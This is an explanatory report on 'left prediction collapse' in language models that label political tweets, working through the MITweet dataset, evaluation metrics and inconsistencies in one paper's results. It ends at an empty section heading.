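# Left prediction collapse in language models that classify political text, and the calibration methods proposed to correct it

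## How language models are used to label political text

Political text classification sorts speeches, news articles and social media posts by political leaning, most often into left, center and right. For decades, researchers paid people, known as annotators, to read and label each text. Since the early 2020s, many have instead used large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can process far more text than any team of readers. To check a model, researchers compare its labels on a sample with human annotators' labels, which they treat as the ground truth. In some of these checks, models have labeled texts "Left" far more often than the annotators did, and several research groups have proposed ways to correct this.

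### From a tweet to a label

To label a tweet's political leaning, a researcher can put it in a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. The prompt might start with the instruction "Classify the political leaning of this tweet. Answer with one word: Left, Center or Right." The tweet follows, as in this invented example, "My property tax went up 11% and the schools got worse. Cut the budget and let parents pick the school." The method is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a few.

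The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, and the researcher keeps the three scores that belong to the allowed answers. A function called softmax turns those three into probabilities that add up to one. For Left the formula is

p(Left) = exp(z_L) / [exp(z_L) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_R)]

where z_L, z_C and z_R are the scores for Left, Center and Right, and exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The formulas for Center and Right have the same denominator, with their own term on top. Suppose the invented tweet gets these scores:

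| Answer | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| Center | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| Right | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |

The label is the answer with the highest probability, so the model labels this tweet Left. Most American annotators would probably label it Right because it asks for lower taxes and school choice, in which case the model is wrong. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of the probabilities, while adding 1 to the Left score alone multiplies the odds of Left against each other label by about 2.7. If a model's Left score is somewhat too high for every text, its errors will therefore mostly be texts wrongly labeled Left.

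Many commercial models return only text, so the researcher has to extract the label from the answer. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three small open models, used a program that lowercased each answer, removed the punctuation and matched the rest against the permitted labels. Other researchers ask for a number. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score news transcripts from 0 (strong liberal bias) to 100 (strong conservative bias). When they needed categories, they counted scores below 40 as liberal and scores above 60 as conservative. A small uniform shift in the scores can therefore change the label of texts close to a cut-off.

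A language model first passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which has a few thousand entries in a model of modest size. The last step, the readout, turns the final hidden state into scores, essentially by taking a different weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, write the hidden state as a vector h and the scores as z_L, z_C and z_R, and they treat the hidden state and the readout as separate places where a labelling error can arise. The hidden state may carry no trace of the tweet's leaning, or the readout weights may overwhelm a clear trace.

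Models also differ in their training. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may respond to a request for a label with another tweet. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable answers, and often then trained to favor the answers human raters prefer. All three models in Kotte's audit are instruction-tuned. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) found in *Only a Little to the Left* that instruction-tuned models generally gave more left-leaning answers to opinion questions than base models did.

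### Labelling a text and stating an opinion

Ideology classification, the task in the example, assigns a text to left, center or right, overall or on a single issue. The label describes the text, not necessarily its author. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) states this explicitly about its own left, right and neutral labels for election posts.

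Stance detection asks whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target. The invented tweet is for school choice and against higher property taxes, so its stance label depends on the target, while its ideological label stays the same. An "against" label therefore doesn't by itself show which side a text is on. In the United States, a tweet against abortion usually leans right, and a tweet against a border wall usually leans left.

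To test a model's own opinions, researchers give it statements and record whether it agrees, rather than giving it text to classify. The most common test is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that gives an economic and a social score. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with 300 sampled combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. On average, most of the models scored as left-libertarian, but the scores varied considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

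Researchers disagree about how far to trust leftward scores on political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) attributes part of the leftward result to the model adapting its answers to the type of person who seems to be asking. It also counts 36 right-coded items and 20 left-coded items on the Political Compass, so a model that tended to agree with everything would drift to the right. This makes the leftward scores harder to dismiss as an artifact of the questionnaire.

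Even a solid questionnaire result would not show that a model mislabels texts. Agreeing with a statement is different from recognizing which side it comes from, and a left-wing political scientist can easily identify a conservative tweet. Questionnaire results do not reliably predict even other kinds of political opinion. Joel P. (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared the answers of 66 models to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with those of members of parliament, then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models' votes matched the recommendations of centrist parties better than those of left-wing parties, although earlier questionnaire studies had placed such models left of center.

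Only tests of labelling can show whether a model's stated opinions affect its labels. Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political personas and detect hate speech. The personas made less difference than the size of the model or the group under attack, and no simple rule linked a position on the political compass to a pattern of errors. Dutta and colleagues repeated their television study with four other models, including xAI's Grok, which earlier work had placed on the right. All four agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4o did, but their scores differed in political orientation, roughly in line with the leanings reported in earlier studies. It seems that a model can order texts correctly from left to right while placing all of them somewhat too far to one side.

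Some studies measure political bias within the labelling task itself. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) changes only the politician's name in a political sentence and records whether the model's sentiment label changes. The labels favored politicians of the left and disfavored those of the right. Other studies infer a model's opinions from its errors. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models label news articles as left, right or center and treated the mistakes as a possible sign of the models' own ideology. This inference is uncertain because a model may return "Left" too often for reasons other than ideology, such as how the prompt defines the word or a high score the word has before any article appears.

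### Two meanings of calibration

In machine learning, calibration usually means that probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a set of texts a 0.63 probability of being Left, annotators should have marked about 63 percent of them as Left. A common way to correct an overconfident model is to divide all its scores by the same number. Dividing the three scores in the example by 2 lowers the probability of Left from 0.63 to 0.48. This may be a better estimate of the model's reliability, but Left still has the highest score, so the label does not change.

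Calibration can also mean removing a systematic lean toward one label, which requires changing the scores relative to one another. If a researcher finds that the Left score is consistently 1.5 too high and subtracts that amount, the probabilities in the example become 0.27 for Left, 0.27 for Center and 0.45 for Right, and the tweet's label changes to Right. Xia and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write of "calibrated logits", as does the rest of this report.

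A classifier's probabilities can match how often annotators used each label even when its predicted labels do not. If annotators marked half the tweets in a collection Left, a fifth Center and the rest Right, a model that gives every tweet the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 matches those frequencies exactly. But it labels every tweet Left, because Left always has the highest probability.

### Who relies on the labels

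Media researchers were early users of language models for this task. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate more than 140,000 articles from ten news publishers on a scale from −5 (aligned with the Democrats) to +5 (aligned with the Republicans). On a test set of 50 articles, the model's ratings correlated with those of three doctoral students at 0.80 on average, and the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.76. This is good agreement, but the correlation would be the same if the model shifted every rating by a constant amount toward one party. Haider and colleagues also caution that the human and model ratings could both be biased.

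In the television study by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 86,131 transcript segments, and a smaller neural network trained on those scores then rated the remaining 3.4 million. Any consistent lean in GPT-4o's scores would pass into the network's ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with human coders was reassuring, at 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.88 among the coders themselves.

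Social scientists use the same method on party programs, speeches and scholarship. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) averaged several models' estimates to place parties on six issues, and the results correlated highly with country specialists' ratings. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, cites work in which GPT-4 classified political tweets better than experts and crowd workers. Online platforms can also use labels for content moderation, where a political lean would affect what happens to people's posts.

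Some studies draw their main finding almost directly from how the labels lean. Manzi (2026), in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, used language models to code about 600,000 abstracts and found that roughly 90 percent of the politically relevant articles leaned left. A classifier with a strong preference for Left could produce such a figure from a much more balanced literature. Manzi tested for such problems. Dolan (2026), in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt*, recounts that the model placed summaries from known political organizations on the correct side and found no politics in papers on theoretical mathematics. Manzi also reports that the results held up under other datasets and methods. But texts from political organizations are easy to classify, and a small bias in the scores would affect the labels most for abstracts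 that lean only slightly. Dolan lists the model's own bias among the study's caveats.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. For ideology and frame classification, the figure exceeded 65 percent in some set-ups. Stronger models have appeared since, but in the study high accuracy lowered the risk without removing it. The most common fault was missing a real difference. A classifier that gives nearly everything the same label would be expected to cause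 this, but other kinds of error can too.

In Kotte's audit, a one-sided labelling error reversed a result. The stance task used 280 tweets about abortion, and annotators marked 189 of them (67.5 percent) as against. Zephyr, one of the three models, labelled only 78 (27.9 percent) that way. A researcher relying only on Zephyr's labels would report that a minority of the tweets opposed abortion, when about two thirds did. The other two models put the share at 43.9 percent, also below half. Most of the missed tweets were labelled as having no stance, so the drift was toward neutrality, not the left. Zephyr's estimate stayed between 25.0 and 29.6 percent under all four wordings of the prompt.

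Errors in opposite directions can be harder to notice because they cancel out in the total. When Kotte tested hate-speech detection on 500 tweets, Zephyr labeled 43 percent of them hateful, which was exactly the true share, even though it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones.

Left prediction collapse, which Xia and colleagues named in January 2026, is an extreme one-sided error. A classifier labels most texts "Left", including most of those that annotators marked Center or Right.

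## The experiment that named the collapse, and how it is measured

Xia and colleagues described left prediction collapse in a short paper written mainly to propose a correction. They had two small open models from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, label tweets zero-shot, and they compared the answers with human labels. They report that Qwen answered "Left" almost exclusively, whether annotators had marked a tweet Left, Center or Right. But given the make-up of the dataset, the accuracy and macro-F1 in the same paper do not look like the scores of a model that behaves this way.

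### The tweets and their labels

In *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, MITweet, from about 41,500 English tweets on 14 contested topics, such as abortion, the war in Ukraine and Black Lives Matter. They removed duplicates, very short and very long tweets, and tweets that attracted little attention, then drew about 17,000 of the rest to annotate.

Liu and colleagues had three of their 56 trained annotators read each tweet. For each of twelve issue dimensions, or facets, the annotators first decided whether the tweet expressed a position on it. If it did, they marked the position Left, Center or Right. Center meant a centrist position, so a plain news report counted as unrelated to the facet. The majority label became the ground truth, and Liu and colleagues discarded tweets on which the annotators could not agree. They kept about 74 percent,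 or 12,594 tweets, so the dataset lacks many of the tweets that people found hardest to classify. Agreement was high, averaging 83.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It ranged from 68.6 for views on justice to 93.0 for cultural values.

A model has to label a tweet on a given facet rather than as a whole, because a single tweet can have several labels and they may differ. One published example defends abortion rights, and its labels are Left on ethics, Left on social change and Right on personal rights. In all, 11,649 tweets relate to at least one facet, and together they have 17,105 labels. *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (Chatterjee and Bauer, 2026) uses the same number of labels, split into 11,992 for training, 2,571 for validation and 2,542 for testing.

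| Facet | Left | Center | Right | Share Left | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Regime | 39 | 14 | 59 | 34.8% | Right, 52.7% |
| State Structure | 67 | 88 | 136 | 23.0% | Right, 46.7% |
| Economic Orientation | 294 | 297 | 168 | 38.7% | Center, 39.1% |
| Economic Equality | 520 | 119 | 33 | 77.4% | Left, 77.4% |
| Ethical Pursuit | 1,976 | 465 | 494 | 67.3% | Left, 67.3% |
| Church-State Relations | 33 | 17 | 18 | 48.5% | Left, 48.5% |
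| Cultural Value | 95 | 11 | 48 | 61.7% | Left, 61.7% |
| Diplomatic Strategy | 711 | 421 | 440 | 45.2% | Left, 45.2% |
| Military Force | 132 | 575 | 1,130 | 7.2% | Right, 61.5% |
| Social Development | 1,236 | 287 | 214 | 71.2% | Left, 71.2% |
| Justice Orientation | 3,058 | 281 | 113 | 88.6% | Left, 88.6% |
| Personal Right | 171 | 241 | 3,104 | 4.9% | Right, 88.3% |
| All facets | 8,332 | 2,816 | 5,957 | 48.7% | Left, 48.7% |

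Almost half of the labels are Left, so a model that always answers Left is correct almost half the time. The facets also differ in size and balance. Personal Right has 3,516 labels, 88 percent of them Right, while Church-State Relations has only 68 labels. Five facets (Personal Right, Justice Orientation, Ethical Pursuit, Military Force and Social Development) account for 79 percent of the labels.

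### Reading the heat map

Xia and colleagues present Qwen's answers as a heat map of a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the model gave. In this invented example, annotators have labeled 100 tweets and a model with a strong lean to the left has labeled them again:

| Annotators' label | Model: Left | Model: Center | Model: Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
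| Left | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Center | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Right | 21 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 81 | 10 | 9 | 100 |

The heat map is row-normalized, so each cell shows a percentage of its row's total. In the example, the Left row becomes 90, 6 and 4 percent, the Center row 75, 20 and 5, and the Right row 70, 10 and 20. Row-normalizing makes it easy to see how the model classifies tweets with each true label, but it hides how many tweets each label has. In MITweet, a row for 2,816 Center labels would look as important as a row for 8,332 Left ones.

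The diagonal of the row-normalized table gives each label's recall, the share of its texts that the model labeled correctly. Here recall is 90 percent for Left and 20 percent for both Center and Right. In a total collapse, recall is 100 percent for Left and zero for the other two, and every cell in the Left column of the heat map is 100. Xia and colleagues describe nearly this pattern in Qwen, though they set no threshold for when a lean becomes a collapse.

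A simpler check compares how often the model uses a label with how often the annotators did. The model in the example labels 81 percent of the tweets Left, and the annotators labeled 50 percent Left. The predicted share follows from the true shares and the Left column of the row-normalized table:

predicted share of Left = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.81

This check doesn't require matching individual texts, but it can miss errors that cancel out, as in Kotte's hate-speech test. Comparing the model's share of Left labels with the true share is also essential, because a perfect model would label 89 percent of the tweets Left on the Justice Orientation facet.

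Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, proposed a measure that depends less on the mix of true labels. They were studying models that favor an option letter, such as A, in multiple-choice tests. Simply counting the model's answers would be misleading if A were the right answer more often than the other letters, so they compared recalls. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

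RStd = √{[(r_L − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_R − r̄)²] / 3}

where r_L, r_C and r_R are the recalls for Left, Center and Right, and r̄ is their average. In the example the average is 43.3 percent and RStd is 33 percentage points. A model that always answers Left scores 47.1, the highest possible value with three labels, and a model with equal recalls scores zero.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, applied RStd to labels for and against a target, calculating it separately for each target and averaging the results. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average ranged from 5.4 points on tweets about three American presidential candidates to 28.4 on a dataset covering a wide variety of topics. These imbalances are substantial, but well below that of a model that gives only one answer.

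RStd has two weaknesses as a measure of left prediction collapse. It doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a model that always answers Right scores 47.1, the same as one that always answers Left. Using it also means treating any difference in recall as a sign of bias. That is reasonable for option letters because researchers can shuffle the answers among them, and Zheng and colleagues found that the imbalance barely changed when they did. This check isn't possible for political text. If left-wing tweets happen to be more explicit than right-wing ones, an unbiased model will recognize more of them and RStd will rise.

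Chatterjee and Bauer measure the most serious mistakes with a reversal rate, the share of Left and Right texts to which the model gives the opposite label. In the example it is 23 out of 80, or 29 percent. This combined rate does not show that nearly all the reversals were in one direction, with 21 of the 30 Right tweets labeled Left and only 2 of the 50 Left tweets labeled Right. On MITweet, always answering Left would reverse 41.7 percent of the Left and Right labels. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reversed 33.1 percent even after Chatterjee and Bauer trained it on the dataset, so a high reversal rate on MITweet is not limited to zero-shot models. To identify a left prediction collapse, a researcher needs the rows of the confusion matrix, or at least the recall for each label together with the predicted shares.

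### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of all labels that the model gets right, is 55 percent in the example. Answering Left to all 100 tweets would give 50 percent, so accuracy barely distinguishes a model that recognizes some Center and Right tweets from one that recognizes none. Macro-F1 distinguishes them much better. For each label, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct:

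F1 = 2 × correct answers / (texts with that true label + texts the model gave that label)

The F1 for Left is 2 × 45 / (50 + 81), or 0.69. It is 0.27 for Center and 0.31 for Right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.42, usually written as 42. If the model answered Left every time, F1 would be 0.67 for Left and zero for the other two labels, and macro-F1 would fall to 22.

Because MITweet has twelve facets, researchers must also choose how to combine their scores. They can calculate the scores for each facet and average them, so that the 68 church-state labels together count as much as the 3,516 on personal rights, or they can pool all the labels and calculate the scores once. Liu and colleagues report both, calling the first "macro" and the second "micro". These names are easy to confuse with the averaging over classes within macro-F1.

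Xia and colleagues do not state which method they used, but an error in their results table suggests that they reported facet averages. The table lists a fine-tuned model, BERTweet, with 62.50 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 41.72, which are the facet averages for a different model, BERT, in Liu and colleagues' paper. If the rest of the table was compiled the same way, the scores for Qwen and Llama-3 are also facet averages.

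The label counts are enough to calculate how various rules that ignore the tweets' text would score. The table compares these scores with Xia and colleagues' results, all as facet averages.

| Rule or model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 47.4 | 19.9 |
| Always the facet's commonest label | 62.4 | 25.2 |
| Random guess, each label equally likely | 33.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, zero-shot | 44.93 | 36.55 |
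| Qwen-2.5-7B, with definitions | 49.25 | 32.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, few-shot | 48.87 | 37.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 46.96 | 37.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, with definitions | 50.82 | 33.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, few-shot | 54.35 | 36.98 |

In the zero-shot setting, neither model is more accurate than a rule that always answers Left, and both are at least 15 points less accurate than a rule that gives each facet its most common label. This does not depend on the guess about averaging, because with all the labels pooled, always answering Left gives an accuracy of 48.7 percent and a macro-F1 of 21.8, and both models are less accurate than that.

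The models' macro-F1 scores are much higher than the always-Left rule's, but Qwen beats random guessing by only about 7 points and Llama-3 by about 8. Random guessing is the harder baseline because it uses all three labels, which macro-F1 rewards. The models are evidently picking up something from the tweets, but not much.

### Why the heat map and the scores do not match

Neither model can have collapsed completely, because that would give a macro-F1 of 19.9. Whether a near-complete collapse could produce Qwen's scores depends on how accurate its few other answers were.

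A model that ignored the tweet and answered Left 90 percent of the time, and Center and Right 5 percent of the time each, would have an accuracy of 45.3 percent on MITweet, close to Qwen's 44.93 percent. But its macro-F1 would be only about 24, compared with Qwen's 36.55.

Suppose instead that the model's Center and Right answers were all correct. It labels every Left tweet correctly, along with a tenth of the Center and Right tweets, and answers Left to the rest. Its macro-F1 would rise to about 33, which is closer to Qwen's score, but its accuracy would be 52.6 percent, well above Qwen's. A model that nearly always answers Left can only fall below 47.4 percent accuracy if it mislabels more Left tweets than it labels Center and Right tweets correctly. Qwen's accuracy is below 47.4 percent. On an ordinary reading of the table, then, Qwen used Center and Right fairly often, sometimes correctly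 and sometimes on tweets that annotators had marked Left.

The two averaging methods could account for some of the discrepancy, though this is unlikely. If the heat map pools all the labels, the five largest facets dominate it, while they make up only five twelfths of a facet average. Qwen might therefore have collapsed on the large facets and done well on the small ones. But if Qwen had answered Left to everything on the five largest facets, it would have needed an average macro-F1 of about 49 on the other seven to reach its overall score. None of the models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset averaged more than 43 on those seven, and Qwen was given no examples.

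The heat map might instead cover a single facet or a sample of tweets. The answers might also have been read in different ways, for example from the three label scores for the heat map and from generated text for the table. If Qwen sometimes gave an answer that was none of the three labels, and Xia and colleagues counted it as wrong, this would lower the accuracy without changing the heat map, but it wouldn't explain the high macro-F1. Xia and colleagues' later analysis also suggests that the collapse was incomplete in at least one case. It includes a group of Left and Right tweets that a model had labeled Center, and a model that always answered Left would have produced no such group.

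A test by some of MITweet's creators supports the same conclusion. In *Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two older chat models on the dataset, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and published their prompts. The prompt named the facet, defined Left, Center and Right for it, and asked for a brief analysis before the answer. Zero-shot, Llama-2 averaged 45.98 percent accuracy and 35.60 macro-F1 across facets, and GPT-3.5 averaged 48.57 percent and 37.11. These averages are very close to the zero-shot scores of Qwen and Llama-3. But the paper also reports pooled scores, with a macro-F1 of 47.33 for Llama-2 and 53.41 for GPT-3.5, more than twice what always answering Left would score. Facet averages like Qwen's can therefore come from models that have not collapsed.

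Those pooled scores are not evidence of skill. The rule that always gives a facet's most common label has a pooled accuracy of 72.2 percent and a pooled macro-F1 of 57.6, because it answers Right on personal rights and military force and Left on justice. Even with three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had a lower pooled accuracy than this rule, at 68.25 percent, although its pooled macro-F1 was slightly higher, at 60.54.

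### The facets with the lowest scores

Xia and colleagues also list five facets on which zero-shot Llama-3 "suffers the strongest degradation". The label counts again show what the fixed rules would score on these facets.

| Facet | Llama-3 macro-F1, zero-shot | Always Left | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Right | 7.3 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| Military Force | 14.0 | 4.5 | 25.4 |
| Church-State Relations | 32.4 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
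| State Structure | 34.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Diplomatic Strategy | 48.4 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

The first two rows are by far the best evidence of a large one-sided error in Llama-3's answers. On personal rights, where 88 percent of the labels are Right, a macro-F1 of 7.3 is possible only if the model labeled at most about 14 percent of the Right tweets correctly, assuming the test tweets had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. The score doesn't show whether the model labeled the rest Left or Center, because either error would make it very low.

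These two facets also affect a pooled heat map far more than a facet average. Personal Right supplies 52 percent of the Right labels in MITweet, and Military Force another 19 percent. A model that answered Left on these two facets would therefore turn most of a pooled Right row into Left, however well it did on the other ten. If Qwen erred in the same places as Llama-3, this would explain much of the Right row of its heat map. It would explain less of the Center row, since the two facets contain only 29 percent of the Center labels. The collapse would then also depend heavily on what MITweet counts as Right on these two issues, which is an emphasis on individual rights and opposition to war.

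If Llama-3's overall score of 37.43 is an average over all twelve facets, Diplomatic Strategy, at 48.4, cannot be among its five lowest. If it were, the seven unlisted facets would each score at least 48.4, and the average would be at least 39.6. Either Xia and colleagues chose the five listed facets in some other way, perhaps by how much their correction improved them, or the overall score is not a facet average.

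### Adding definitions or examples to the prompt

Xia and colleagues tried two ordinary remedies before their own. In one, schema-aware prompting, they added a description of what Left, Center and Right mean on the facet in question. Accuracy rose by about 4 points for both models, but macro-F1 fell by about 4. They conclude that the models still relied on a dominant prior, a standing preference for one label, rather than telling the positions apart.

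The drop in macro-F1 suggests that the models used the three labels less evenly. But more frequent Left answers cannot fully explain the scores, because answering Left every time would give 47.4 percent accuracy, and the two models reached 49.25 and 50.82 percent. The scores would also change this way if the definitions pushed each model toward the most common label for each facet, since always choosing that label gives high accuracy but low macro-F1. In that case, the definitions would have reduced the lean to the left on some facets while making the answers within each facet more uniform. A confusion matrix for the schema-aware prompt would show which happened, but the paper includes one only for zero-shot Qwen.

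The definitions may have helped Llama-3 on personal rights, but they cannot have helped very much without hurting it on other facets. Given its macro-F1, its zero-shot accuracy on personal rights was at most about 24 percent. Labeling every tweet in that facet Right would have raised that accuracy to 88 percent and the average over all twelve facets by more than 5 points. With the definitions, the average rose by 3.86 points.

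Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama-3's accuracy by 7.4 points to 54.35 percent, the best result of any prompt, but lowered its macro-F1 by half a point. Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.9 points and its macro-F1 by 1.3 points. No prompt brought either model close to the 62.4 percent accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

Small differences in these scores mean little because the scores on small facets are noisy. Liu and colleagues set aside 15 percent of the tweets for testing, which leaves about ten for Church-State Relations. One more correct answer would raise the accuracy on that facet by about 10 points and the average over all facets by nearly a point. When Liu and colleagues trained BERTweet five times with different random seeds, its F1 on Cultural Value, another small facet, had a standard deviation of 13.8 points. Xia and colleagues report no such spread for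 their scores, so Qwen's gain of 1.3 points may well be chance. The changes of 4 points or more are more credible because they appear in both models.

### Missing details

Xia and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2025 and marked it as under review. It leaves out several details needed to reconstruct the zero-shot test.

The wording of the prompt is one of them. If it asked for the overall political leaning of a tweet without naming the facet, the model could give only one answer for a tweet with several labels. The tweet defending abortion rights is Left on two facets and Right on a third, so any answer would be wrong on at least one facet. The natural answer would be Left, and the error would look like a leftward lean. The schema-aware prompt must have referred to the facet in some form, so naming the facet could also account for part of that prompt's effect.

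Xia and colleagues also name the models but don't specify whether they used the base or the instruction-tuned versions, both of which are publicly available. A base model's preference for the word "Left" could have more to do with how common the word is than with politics. For the few-shot test, they describe five examples for each label, which would make fifteen, but their results table has "5-shot". They also name Migration as a facet, but MITweet has no such facet.

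The heat map may still be right. Llama-3's scores on personal rights and military force are so low that they must come from a large, systematic error, and the zero-shot accuracies are poor under either method of averaging. But the claim that a model answers Left almost regardless of the tweet rests on one figure, for one model with 7 billion parameters, under an unpublished prompt. A confusion matrix for each of the twelve facets would show whether Qwen answered Left on all of them or mainly on those where MITweet's annotators most often chose Right.

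## What left and right mean in the human labels

Personal Right and Military Force, the two facets on which zero-shot Llama-3 scored lowest, hold about 71 percent of MITweet's Right labels. MITweet counts support for individual rights and opposition to war as Right, which would surprise many American readers. A model that labels a tweet defending abortion rights "Left" may have interpreted the tweet correctly and used the label in its ordinary sense. Part of the collapse could therefore come from different definitions of left and right.

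### The definitions

Liu and colleagues based their scheme on older sociological scales of political attitudes and added newer issues, such as the Black Lives Matter movement. For each facet, they called one position Left and another Right. The table's last column gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Facet | Left | Right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Regime | Socialism | Capitalism | 92.8 |
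| State Structure | Centralism | Federalism | 88.1 |
| Economic Orientation | Command economy | Market economy | 86.1 |
| Economic Equality | Equal outcomes | Equal opportunities | 77.5 |
| Ethical Pursuit | Ethical liberalism | Ethical conservatism | 80.3 |
| Church-State Relations | Secularism | Union of church and state | 89.3 |
| Cultural Value | Collectivism | Individualism | 93.0 |
| Diplomatic Strategy | Globalism | Isolationism | 90.2 |
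| Military Force | Militarism | Pacifism | 71.6 |
| Social Development | Revolutionism | Reformism | 84.0 |
| Justice Orientation | Just results | Just procedures | 68.6 |
| Personal Right | Social responsibility | Individual right | 75.7 |

Most of these definitions are close to everyday usage. A tweet that wants the government to make the main economic decisions is Left, and so is one that supports same-sex marriage. Social Development is less clear, because its Left position is that social goals need direct and noticeable action, while its Right position is that change should be gradual. The 2021 attack on the US Capitol is one of the dataset's 14 topics, and a tweet praising it could count as Left under that wording.

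On Personal Right, the Left position places more emphasis on fulfilling responsibilities, and the Right position on protecting individual rights. Liu and colleagues call protecting individual rights conservative or right-leaning "in sociology". But the Nolan Chart, one of the models they cite, has separate axes for economic and individual freedom, so it gives little support for treating individual rights as right-wing in themselves. In American politics, the leaning depends on which right is at stake. Defending gun rights usually leans right, and defending abortion rights usually leans left.

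The Left position on Military Force is that a country needs strong armed forces to gain political or economic advantages, and the Right position is that all violence between countries is wrong. This is nearly the reverse of common usage in the United States, where people mostly associate peace movements with the left and calls for a stronger military with the right.

### Where the Right labels come from

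The counts by topic show which tweets these two definitions affect.

| Facet and topic | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Right, women's rights | 29 | 133 | 1,919 |
| Personal Right, abortion | 26 | 61 | 532 |
| Personal Right, the other 12 topics | 116 | 47 | 653 |
| Military Force, war in Ukraine | 111 | 546 | 1,069 |
| Military Force, the other 13 topics | 21 | 29 | 61 |

Tweets about women's rights and abortion make up 79 percent of the Right labels on Personal Right, and tweets about the war in Ukraine make up 95 percent of those on Military Force. Together, these three topics account for 59 percent of all Right labels in the dataset.

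Many tweets labeled Right on one facet are labeled Left on another. In the women's rights topic, 1,639 tweets are Left on Justice Orientation and 1,919 are Right on Personal Right, but only 2,832 tweets have any label. At least 726 tweets must therefore have both labels, so they have no single overall leaning.

The war tweets are also hard to place, because in most Western countries both left-wing and right-wing politicians have condemned Russia's invasion. Condemning it counts as opposing violence between countries, which is the Right, or pacifist, side of Military Force. Liu and colleagues print one tweet with this label that asks why the world did so little when it knew so much before the invasion, although a reader could easily take it as a call for a tougher response.

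The number of Left and Right labels in MITweet depends heavily on these two definitions. If Left and Right were swapped on both facets, the number of Left labels would rise from 8,332 to 12,263, or 72 percent of the total, and the number of Right labels would fall from 5,957 to 2,026, or 12 percent. A model that answered Left nearly three quarters of the time would then match the annotators' totals, whereas under the current definitions it uses the label far too often. The swap is too crude to produce better labels, especially for the war tweets. Still, it is impossible to tell from the predicted share of Left alone whether a model leans left or follows the more common convention.

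### A correction in the wrong direction

Xia and colleagues seem to have used the common convention. They illustrate their correction with three short texts, one of which reads "Military action is necessary to defend national interests." The model labeled this text Left zero-shot and Right after the correction, and they present the change as an improvement.

Under MITweet's definition, Right on this facet means that all violence between countries is wrong, so the text cannot be Right. It is either Left or, on a generous reading, Center. If the annotators followed their instructions, the model's first answer was acceptable and the correction introduced an error. A correction trained on this facet could easily learn to make such errors, because most of its labels are Right and shifting predictions toward Right in general would raise accuracy.

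The other two texts are also oddly categorized. One calls for stronger border control and the other for protecting equal marriage rights, and Xia and colleagues place both under Cultural Value, which MITweet defines as collectivism against individualism. Same-sex marriage appears in the definition of a different facet, Ethical Pursuit. Three examples are too few to judge the accuracy of the correction as a whole, but they raise a doubt about the unpublished prompt with definitions. If it described militarism as Right, it would have made the answers on Military Force worse.

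### How much the two facets explain

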